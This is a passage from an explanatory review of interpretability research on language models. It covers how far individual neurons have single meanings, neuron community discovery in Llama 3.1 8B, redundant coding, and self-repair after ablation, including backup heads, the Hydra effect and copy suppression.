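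Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation. In the passages quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. In recursive generalisation, features share a neuron because each is related to another feature that the neuron already detects, rather than because they rarely occur together, as in superposition.

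In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also re-examined GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 had tried to explain that model's neurons in 2023 and succeeded for only 1.7% of them. Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

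The two figures for GPT-2 XL measure different things. The earlier one counts neurons for which a short explanation predicted more than half of the variation in activity. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test because of its offshoots or weak activations. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also worries that knowing what individual neurons do may not reveal what they do in combination.

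I think Nanda's first objection is the more important one for circuits. With enough freedom, people can find a theme that connects almost any set of examples, so an explanation needs to predict new examples. Even a correct explanation may not give each neuron a single role. If later layers use the "iy" neuron to complete a spelling in one text and to recommend home repairs in another, it belongs to two circuits, even though we can see how its meanings are related.

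Another Goodfire study, "Neurons as an interpretable basis" by Curt Tigges and colleagues, tests descriptions in this stricter way. Shilov and colleagues report that it found sparse computation by neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and that short descriptions could predict when neurons activate strongly. This supports Cammarata's view of strong activations but doesn't show how much weak ones matter. Many weak contributions could together have a large effect, and in some of the toy models they carry out most of the computation.

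### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a task

The search for each of these circuits started with a task that a person chose, and a group of neurons that explains the model's behavior on one prompt may not play the same role on another. Shilov and colleagues, most of whom also work at Goodfire, therefore looked for groups that recur across ordinary text and only then asked what the groups do. They applied this method, which they call neuron community discovery, to Llama 3.1 8B.

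They began with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million chosen for particular behaviours. For each prompt, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, then taking the absolute value. This is the ordinary gradient score, not RelP. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

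Next, they counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together on these lists. Two neurons that each appear often can have a high count by chance, so the researchers converted each count to a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations it is above the count expected by chance. For example, if two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts, we would expect them to appear together on about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together on 1,320, the z-score is about 10. The researchers linked pairs that appeared together at least five times and had a z-score of at least 8.

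This produces a large graph, which an algorithm called Leiden divides into communities of strongly connected neurons. The algorithm looks for the division that maximises

Σ_c [w_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2],

where w_c is the sum of the z-scores inside community c, and n_c is its number of neurons. A community of n_c neurons has n_c(n_c − 1)/2 pairs, so it adds to the total only if its average z-score is above γ. A high γ gives small, tight communities and a low one gives larger communities. Shilov and colleagues pooled the results for six values between 32 and 1,024, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 neurons that were on the lists for more than a fifth of all prompts, and called these "always on".

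Neurons that appear together may still not do anything important together. The researchers therefore ran three tests on about ten million new prompts, for different selections of the layers that each community spans:

- **Necessity:** Zeroing the community's neurons in these layers must change the prediction substantially.
- **Sufficiency:** Zeroing all the other neurons in these layers, except the always-on ones, must leave the prediction nearly unchanged.
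- **Layer necessity:** Zeroing all the neurons in these layers, except the always-on ones, must change the prediction substantially.

The third test matters because a layer may contribute little to a prediction, in which case keeping almost any of its neurons would look sufficient. A change counts as substantial if the KL divergence is at least 0.7, and a prediction counts as nearly unchanged if the divergence is at most 0.2. If the model was originally certain of the next token, these limits correspond to that token's probability falling to about 50% and 82%.

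### Six neurons for "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons in six layers between layers 2 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 random prompts that end in "an", and measured the median change in the model's predictions:

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
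| All except the always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the community and the always-on neurons | 0.053 |

In the last case, only ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers are left, including four that are always on. Removing the six community neurons did more damage than removing all but these ten, perhaps because some of the other neurons push the model towards the wrong words when the six are missing. The community as a whole is clearly necessary, although removing any one of the six has little effect.

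Some other communities do more than choose between word forms. Removing one group of seven neurons stopped the model from repeating the filename "Delta" from earlier in a text. A group of 42 helped with multiplication, including completing "799 = 17 x" with "47". A group of eight neurons involved in addition is in layers 18 and 19, a location that fits well with Feucht and colleagues' result.

### How much of the model's behaviour they cover

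Shilov and colleagues say that a community explains part of a prediction if it passes all three tests in the same set of layers. They found such a community for about one prompt in ten:

| Layers explained by one community | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

Limiting communities to 16 neurons reduces the first figure to 6.7%, so most of the coverage does not depend on the larger groups.

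A prompt can easily pass by chance when only one layer out of 32 has to be explained, because there are thousands of communities and each can pass in different sets of layers. To see how many prompts would pass anyway, the researchers did a separate run with one million prompts, in which they shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of the test prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The real communities therefore do much better than chance, but a fair share of the 10.3% may not reflect meaningful groups.

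A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, sorted the communities for one value of γ by what they do. The labels may sometimes be wrong, but they give a rough picture:

| Behaviour | Share of communities | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
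| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Anything else | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Common phrases such as "each other" top the list, and many other communities just make a particular word less likely. A safety researcher would probably care most about retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and recalling facts, but this category accounts for under 3% of the covered prompts. At this value of γ, communities cover only 5.7% of prompts, so the method explains part of a retrieval or computation on fewer than one prompt in 500.

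The method could be missing many others. It scores and removes neurons only at the final token position, but much of the computation may happen at earlier positions. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the numbers where they occur and others may add them at the equals sign. Leiden also assigns each neuron to only one community for a given γ, so a neuron with several functions can be separated from some of the neurons it works with. The 10.3% is therefore not an upper limit on how much of the model small groups of neurons could explain, but it is also far from showing that most of the model works this way.

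### Whether this contradicts superposition

A circuit can use few neurons even if each of those neurons is part of many circuits, as in Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction. Someone who traced one of the small networks in that construction would find a sparse neuron circuit, even though the model has a lot of superposition.

To rule this out, we would need to know what else the neurons do, which we cannot learn by testing agreement alone. Community discovery uses much more varied text, and 99.7% of the prompts on which the full "an" community passed its tests ended in "an". This shows that the group is specialised, but its individual neurons may not be. Cammarata's claim about individual neurons challenges superposition more directly, but so far it rests on a preliminary audit.

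de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, asked a related question: do the individual entries of a model's hidden states mean anything, or do only directions matter? Suppose one entry tracks whether a word is plural and another tracks whether it is a verb. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new entry mixes the two properties, even though all the distances between words stay the same. If the original axes were arbitrary, they should match the axes of other models no better than rotated ones do.

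One study compared 12 models on 627 sentences. It matched each entry in one model's activation vector to the entry in another model whose activity was most similar, then measured the correlation on sentences not used for matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. They also matched human brain activity and linguistic properties better than randomly rotated axes did, but they fell well short of the best rotation found.

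de Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". Their study concerns hidden states rather than the neurons inside MLP blocks, where we would expect the axes to matter more. It also doesn't count features, so it can't tell us whether a model represents more of them than it has dimensions. But it does suggest that we don't have to choose between neurons that each have one clear meaning and neurons that are no better than random directions.

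The toy model of superposition contains a similar mixture, in which common features got their own neurons and rarer ones shared. Shilov and colleagues suggest that language models may likewise reserve small groups of neurons for frequent computations that need precise answers, such as grammar and closing brackets. This would make superposition less widespread but still be compatible with it, since rarer features could share neurons. The behaviours they found fit this suggestion, but their method discovers frequent behaviours more easily, so it could have produced a similar list even if rare behaviours also had their own neurons.

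## Redundant coding: why a network might do the same work in several places

Researchers can often remove parts of a trained network with almost no effect. One possible reason is redundant coding, in which several units carry the same information or push towards the same output. This is surprising in a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, because redundancy seems to take up space that is already scarce. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses capacity, the fraction of a dimension each feature gets, to measure how a network divides this space. In the pentagon code, five features share two dimensions equally, so each has a capacity of 2/5.

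### Averaging away interference

The two ideas fit together if repetition is what allows features to share neurons. Suppose k neurons each carry the value x of one feature, and interference from other features adds an error e_j to neuron j. Each error averages zero and has variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the k neurons is x plus an error of variance

(σ² + σ² + … + σ²)/k² = σ²/k.

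With a typical error of 0.5 on each neuron, 25 neurons bring the error of the average down to 0.1.

But there is a cost. If every feature uses k neurons instead of one, each neuron has to serve k times as many features, so σ² grows k times larger. Take 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, ten of which are active with a value of 1. Each feature connects to randomly chosen neurons with weights of +1 or −1:

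| Neurons per feature | Features per neuron | Error variance of one neuron | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

The final variance is the same, but the errors differ in size and frequency. With one neuron per feature, the reading is exactly right about 99% of the time and otherwise usually wrong by 1, which looks the same as a real feature. With 100 neurons per feature, most readings are slightly wrong, typically by 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 removes nearly all of these small errors but can't remove an error of 1, so repetition helps because a non-linear step follows it. As in the universal-AND construction, losing one of the 100 neurons barely changes the reading.

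Averaging works much less well if the errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k),

which never falls below ρσ². In the first example, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the error with 25 neurons from 0.1 to 0.18, and no number of neurons can bring it below 0.16. Errors are correlated when the same feature disturbs several of the neurons in the same direction. They can also be correlated when different features do so, if those features often occur together, like "December" and "Christmas".

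Some image classifiers seem to average out independent errors. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last hidden layer of several such networks. When the layer was wide enough, its neurons tended to form groups that carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a test of this on layers of 512 or 1,024 neurons. The experimenters kept k randomly chosen neurons, set the others to zero, and measured the network's error on new images, using 500 random subsets for each value of k. Above a critical size, the error fell in proportion to 1/√k, as it does when we average k noisy measurements. But these networks sort images into only 10 or 100 classes, so the noise need not come from a shortage of dimensions.

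### Codes that correct errors

Engineers face a similar trade-off when they send messages over a noisy line. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, applied their mathematics to neural networks. The noise in their main example is dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction D of the neurons at each step. A code without any redundancy loses that fraction of its information at every layer, so after N layers it keeps

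(1 − D)^N.

If dropout has rate D, a code that never corrects its errors keeps only a fraction 1 − D of its remaining information at each layer, so the loss grows exponentially with depth. A code that corrects its errors at each layer can keep 1 − D throughout. With 10% dropout and 12 layers, the uncorrected code keeps 28% of the information and the corrected one keeps 90%. Marshall and Kirchner also trained a very deep network with dropout and found that it learned to avoid the exponential loss.

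A network can be redundant without containing exact copies. Suppose it has to protect two features, a and b, against the loss of any one neuron. Duplicating each one takes four neurons, but three are enough if they output a, b and a + b. If the first neuron fails, the network can still recover a by subtracting b from the sum. The third neuron looks polysemantic because it responds to both features, but its purpose here is to protect against damage, since two neurons would be enough to represent both features.

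Marshall and Kirchner measure a layer's redundancy by how much of the variance in its activity lies along a few directions. The more concentrated the variance, the more the neurons repeat one another. In a network trained to reconstruct images, early and late layers were more redundant than the middle ones. In GPT-2 XL, every layer had fairly little redundancy by this measure. The method detects only linear relationships between neurons and does not show which of the information the model uses.

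### Heads that researchers can remove

Some of the earliest evidence of redundancy in transformers came from removing attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews two studies from 2019. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that most contributed little to its performance. Voita and colleagues gave each head an adjustable switch and trained the model to rely on as few heads as possible. Both studies suggested that a model could lose most of its heads without failing badly.

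A head can be removable because it is idle, even if no other part of the network does the same work. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still attend somewhere. Some heads put the surplus weight on a marker at the start of the text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that these heads explain much of the apparent redundancy.

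A head that appears redundant may also do something that the test doesn't measure. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury (2026) removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. The model became slightly better at predicting the Wikipedia text used to identify these heads as redundant, but the number of memorised passages it could reproduce fell by 91.5%.

Other heads have no substitute. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that removing a single head often left a model's accuracy on reasoning problems unchanged or improved it. But in several of the tests, removing one particular head in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero.

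### Random neurons that do nearly as well as the whole layer

Pruning methods usually select which parts of a network to remove, but Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) chose at random in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They took image classifiers such as ResNet50, kept a random subset of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, and trained a linear classifier on those neurons for a new task. In ResNet50, 20% of that layer's 2,048 neurons were enough to come within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. Different random subsets gave very similar results, so the useful information was spread across the layer rather than held in a few special neurons, which they call diffused redundancy.

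How much they could discard depended on the task. This table shows the share of ResNet50's neurons they could drop while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

| Task | Number of classes | Share of neurons dropped |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90% |
| Pets | 37 | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50% |
| Flowers | 102 | 20% |

Nanda and colleagues also explain that a random subset of neurons can work because it captures most of the important variation in the layer's activity. Subsets with more than about 20% of the neurons did nearly as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which that activity varies most. The redundancy faded as they made the layer narrower. When the layer had only eight neurons, they needed over 90% of them to match the full layer's accuracy. So diffused redundancy appears when a layer has more neurons than it needs, which makes it poor evidence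 that networks repeat features to cope with crowding.

Later studies of text embeddings (vectors that summarise a passage) also found that redundancy depends on the task. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two models lost very little classification accuracy when the experimenters kept only the first eight dimensions, about 0.2% of the total. Retrieval (finding the passages that match a query) got steadily worse as the experimenters removed dimensions. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) found a similar difference within one model. Its classification scores stayed nearly flat down to 256 dimensions, but its retrieval scores had already fallen at 1,024.

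These experiments show that a subset contains enough information for a task, but they don't show that the original network would keep working with only that subset, except in the test with 500 random subsets. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset, and the classifier could learn to make up for the missing neurons. The later layers of a language model can't learn to do this during an ablation because their weights are fixed.

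### Why single ablations miss redundant parts

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each output 1 when a name has occurred before, and a later part of the network computes

C = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B).

This is an OR gate, because C is 1 if at least one head outputs 1:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, removing one of two active heads has no effect on the output, while restoring one of two inactive heads brings back the whole output. Measuring logits therefore doesn't reveal the removed head's role, and neither does measuring gradients. When both heads are active, the input to the ReLU is −1, so a small change in A or B has no effect and both gradients are zero.

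*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three search methods on a small transformer with an OR gate, where either of two inputs, A or B, is enough to produce the output. None of the methods identified both inputs. A method that deletes connections one by one can fail because removing A changes nothing, so the method deletes it and then has to keep B. The resulting circuit is sufficient but not necessary, since the full model can still use A when B is missing.

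*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and adders, whose inputs each contribute separately. It proves that noising, which corrupts parts of a network, can't find every input of an OR gate, and that denoising, which restores them, can't find every input of an AND gate. It also proves that both methods find every input of an adder. Most search methods rely on noising, so they are poorly suited to finding redundancy. A researcher who doesn't know which gates a circuit contains should use both noising and denoising.

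Another solution is to remove parts in groups, but there are far too many groups to test every one. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three. The 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. Large ablations can also push later parts far outside their normal range, and some of the damage may then be unrelated to the missing computation.

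Researchers therefore need a way to choose promising groups. Richard Zhe Wang (2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) does this from the weights alone in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. The method measures how strongly the directions one component writes to the residual stream overlap with those another reads from it, then groups closely connected heads. One group contained all five induction heads and two of the three Name Mover Heads from the IOI circuit. Ablating this group destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text.

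To tell whether the parts of a group are redundant, we have to compare the effect of removing them together with the effects of removing them separately. A large joint effect is not enough, because the group may contain one essential part whose removal alone would destroy the behaviour. In the OR gate, removing either part alone does nothing, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. If both parts are essential, removing either one does all the damage, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

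This comparison casts doubt on one claim of redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, with a ratio of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. The paper takes this as evidence that the features carry copies of the same information. But if each feature could replace the others, removing one should have had little effect, and removing all of them should have had a larger effect than the sum. The ratios fit better with features that depend on one another or affect the same later features.

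### Every combination of the "an" neurons

A small group allows a much more thorough test. Shilov and colleagues returned to the six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Six neurons have only 2⁶ = 64 subsets, so the researchers tested all of them on 100 prompts. They measured the mean KL divergence from the original prediction:

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
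|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 alone produces most of the group's effect, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Even the pair in layers 5 and 12 can replace it fairly well.

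Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. It doesn't require any neuron to act as a backup. Suppose that without the six neurons, words starting with a vowel trail other words by 4 logits, and each neuron adds 2 in their favour. With all six, these words lead by 8 logits and get 99.97% of the probability. Losing one neuron reduces this to 99.75%, losing three to 88%, and losing all six to 1.8%. Each neuron contributes the same amount, but losing the first barely changes the probability because the other five still give these words a 6-logit lead. The real neurons contribute unequally, but losing one may have little effect for the same reason.

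The experiment has two limitations. The researchers had already removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, so the results don't show exactly how the intact model would respond. They had also chosen prompts on which the group passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency, which partly guaranteed a low divergence with all six neurons and a high one with none, but not the results for the other subsets.

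Other small groups have much less redundancy and can depend on a single neuron. Shilov and colleagues ran the same test on the seven neurons that help the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. For a word the model had been certain of, a divergence of this size would mean its probability fell to about 0.06%.

### Copies and substitutes

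Redundant parts can be copies of one another, or they can be different structures that do the same job, which is called degeneracy. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates the difference with two boats, one with two identical engines and the other with sails and oars. Edelman and Gally brought together the evidence for degeneracy in biology in 2001. According to *Multistability and metastability*, their examples ranged from the genetic code to social communication.

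We can't tell from the ablations of the "an" neurons which kind of redundancy this is. The neurons are in different layers and so receive different inputs, but they could still be responding to the same signal. To find out, we would need prompts on which one neuron fails to respond but another still does.

### What might cause redundancy

Dropout is an obvious possible cause of redundancy, since it penalizes a network for relying on any single neuron. In Marshall and Kirchner's image network, more dropout generally concentrated the activity in fewer directions, which they interpret as more redundancy. But Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and found that the rate made almost no difference to diffused redundancy. The two studies used different networks and different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Dropout may increase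 some kinds of redundancy, but the ordinary ResNet50 is highly redundant without it.

A network might also learn redundancy because averaging reduces noise. The classifiers that Doimo and colleagues studied benefit from averaging, but this doesn't prove that the benefit caused the redundancy. If it did, we might expect noisier networks to use more neurons for each function. In Linsefors's preliminary experiments with small networks, however, noisy inputs made the circuits use fewer neurons.

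Redundancy also depends on training. Doimo and colleagues found groups of redundant neurons only when training included regularisation (measures against overfitting) and the network had reached zero error on its training data. Under those conditions, the number of groups grew in proportion to the layer's width. In the subject-verb agreement circuit of pythia-1b, however, the number of neurons fell as training continued. Training can therefore add redundancy, or remove redundancy left over from an early stage.

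A fourth proposal is that training favours flat regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that redundant networks are flatter because no single weight matters much. The experiments above don't test this, and a simple calculation shows that copying a neuron need not make a network flatter. Take an active neuron with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and replace it with four copies whose weights are all 1/2. The total output is the same, because 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1. If we change every weight by a small random amount of variance s², the variance of the output is

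- s² + s² = 2s² for the single neuron, and
- 8 × (1/2)² × s² = 2s² for the four copies.

The copies are less sensitive to a change in any one weight, but there are four times as many weights. The squared weights also sum to 2 in both versions, so weight decay doesn't favour either. If a layer has neurons to spare, there may be nothing pushing training to create copies like these or to remove them. This fits Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that diffused redundancy is a natural result of a wide layer.

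## What the network's response to damage shows: backup heads and self-repair

If a network has copies of a part, that part can be removable even if the copies' outputs stay the same. But in language models, the remaining parts often change their outputs after an ablation, usually in a way that offsets some of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. A later part can make up for a loss without being a copy of the part that was removed, so self-repair does not prove that networks keep spare copies.

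### Backup Name Mover Heads

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit. They knocked out all three at once, and the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. When they repeated their path patching on the damaged model, they found new heads that directly affected the logits. They chose the eight with the strongest influence and called them Backup Name Mover Heads.

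Only four of the eight backup heads closely resembled Name Movers before the knockout. Of the other four, two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses, in this case the second "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused the compensation.

### Direct and total effects

A part's direct effect on a logit is how much the logit would change if we replaced the part's output and held every other part's output fixed. Since the residual stream is a sum, we can calculate this by multiplying the change in the part's output by the final matrix, with the last rescaling step frozen. An ablation measures the total effect, which is how much the logit changes when the outputs of later parts can change too.

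Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the part's direct effect).

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. If we ablate the head and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who looked only at the ablation would think the head contributed 0.2 and would rank it below a head that adds 0.3 and has no self-repair.

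### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* compares direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers ablated one attention layer or MLP block at a time on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be larger because later parts that rely on the missing output should fail too.

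Later layers compensated in two ways. In the examples shown, when the experimenters ablated an attention layer that supported the answer, attention layer 20 supported it more strongly, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The paper compares this to the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Meanwhile, late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top token, lowered it less.

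These responses can look the same in an ablation. The paper illustrates this with a model whose output is y = x + f. Here x normally equals the input u, and f is a later part that responds to x. For u = 3, two versions of f give:

| Later part | f before ablation | y before ablation | f with x = 0 | y with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases x (f = −x) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces x when it is missing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

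In both rows, x has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of zero, but only the second row contains a substitute. In the first, the signal never reached the output, so there was nothing to replace.

In the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, other heads taking over and MLP blocks suppressing less together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Nearly all the compensation there came from the MLP blocks, so the clearest case was mostly weaker suppression.

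DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair. The paper conjectures that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness much as dropout does.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained how one attention head in GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit, causes self-repair. If earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the token's score, which makes the model less overconfident when it copies.

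When the Name Movers promote "Mary", the head pushes "Mary" back down. If we ablate the Name Movers, the head suppresses "Mary" less, so "Mary" recovers part of the lost score. The head therefore compensates for part of the loss even though it never promotes the right name.

This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact in GPT-2 small and 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

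These studies had used narrow tasks or removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models and measured self-repair on ordinary text, usually a million tokens. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, including some in the last layer. In one of the models, no heads or MLP blocks came after those last-layer heads.

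In that last layer, the repair comes from the final rescaling step, which divides the stream by a number S proportional to its length. A head that supports the right token often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which magnifies everything that is left. The change in the right token's logit is

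(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and a 2% change in scale has repaired more than half of the loss. But the change also magnifies the scores of other tokens, so the repair would usually look smaller if we measured the correct token's lead over a competitor.

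Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they regard this as a rough indication. How often the stream gets shorter also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, it did so on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP block. Suppose an early part adds 10 to a logit, and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 7. If the early part is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. They call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was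 among the ten most important for compensating for one head's removal on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss of the head, so the model did better without it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They also warned that ablation can produce activations that no real text would cause, so some of the repair may be a side effect of the experiment. Still, they thought self-repair would not invalidate most circuit searches, which only need to tell important parts from unimportant ones. The most important parts usually stand out even after partial repair.

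Rushing and Nanda suggested that the iterative inference hypothesis would make self-repair less surprising. It holds that the stream carries a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. If several heads can move names, the first to do so leaves little error for later ones to reduce. In support of this, Rushing and Nanda found that the Backup Name Movers also move names on other text. On the IOI task, these heads started moving names when given the stream that the ordinary Name Movers read. However, heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences didn't seem to have substitutes, so the hypothesis may apply only to some tasks.

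### Searching for backups with conditional co-ablation

Measuring each part's effect separately in the intact model can't reveal a backup that does nothing until another part fails, as in the OR-gate case. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore remove a chosen set of primary heads first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters. The score of head u is

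(size of u's effect with the primary heads removed) − (size of u's effect in the intact model).

To measure the size of an effect, they ablate u, record how much each token's logit changes, and take the variance of these changes, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. A head with an effect of 5 in both conditions scores zero, while one whose effect grows from 0.1 to 2 scores 1.9.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the IOI circuit, using the three Name Movers as the primary heads. If we pick one of the eight known backups and one of the other 133 heads at random, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. The best of the usual methods for estimating each head's importance in the intact model did so 67% of the time. Two other rankings that needed no ablation did about as well as the new method. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output tracked that of the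 Name Movers gave 93%, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 96%. Four of the new method's top eight heads were not known backups. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the new method's score fell to about 40%, so the method wasn't just finding heads that matter more after any damage.

They also measured how much each group of heads directly contributes to the lead of the right name:

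| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The total lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues emphasise that the backup heads' contribution tripled, but the other heads made up for just as much of the loss. One of these, the copy-suppression head, was repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contribution changed most. Some of the compensation in the best-known example of backup heads therefore seems to come from weaker suppression.

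The backups' response still matters, because the lead fell by another 0.57 when Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers but held the backups' outputs at their original values. Rescaling explains little of this response, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers froze the rescaling steps.

Finally, they weakened the Name Movers gradually instead of removing them in one step. At each stage, they measured the further loss from ablating one backup, averaged over the eight, and did the same for random heads:

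| Share of the Name Movers' output removed | Further loss from ablating a backup | Further loss from ablating a random head |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backup heads already have some effect in the intact model, and their importance rises steadily from the first step, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant.

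The evidence beyond this circuit is much weaker. The researchers ran twelve tests with four kinds of primary head and compared each head's score with the amount of repair it carried. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12. The method also requires researchers to know the primary heads in advance.

### Ablation as a dose

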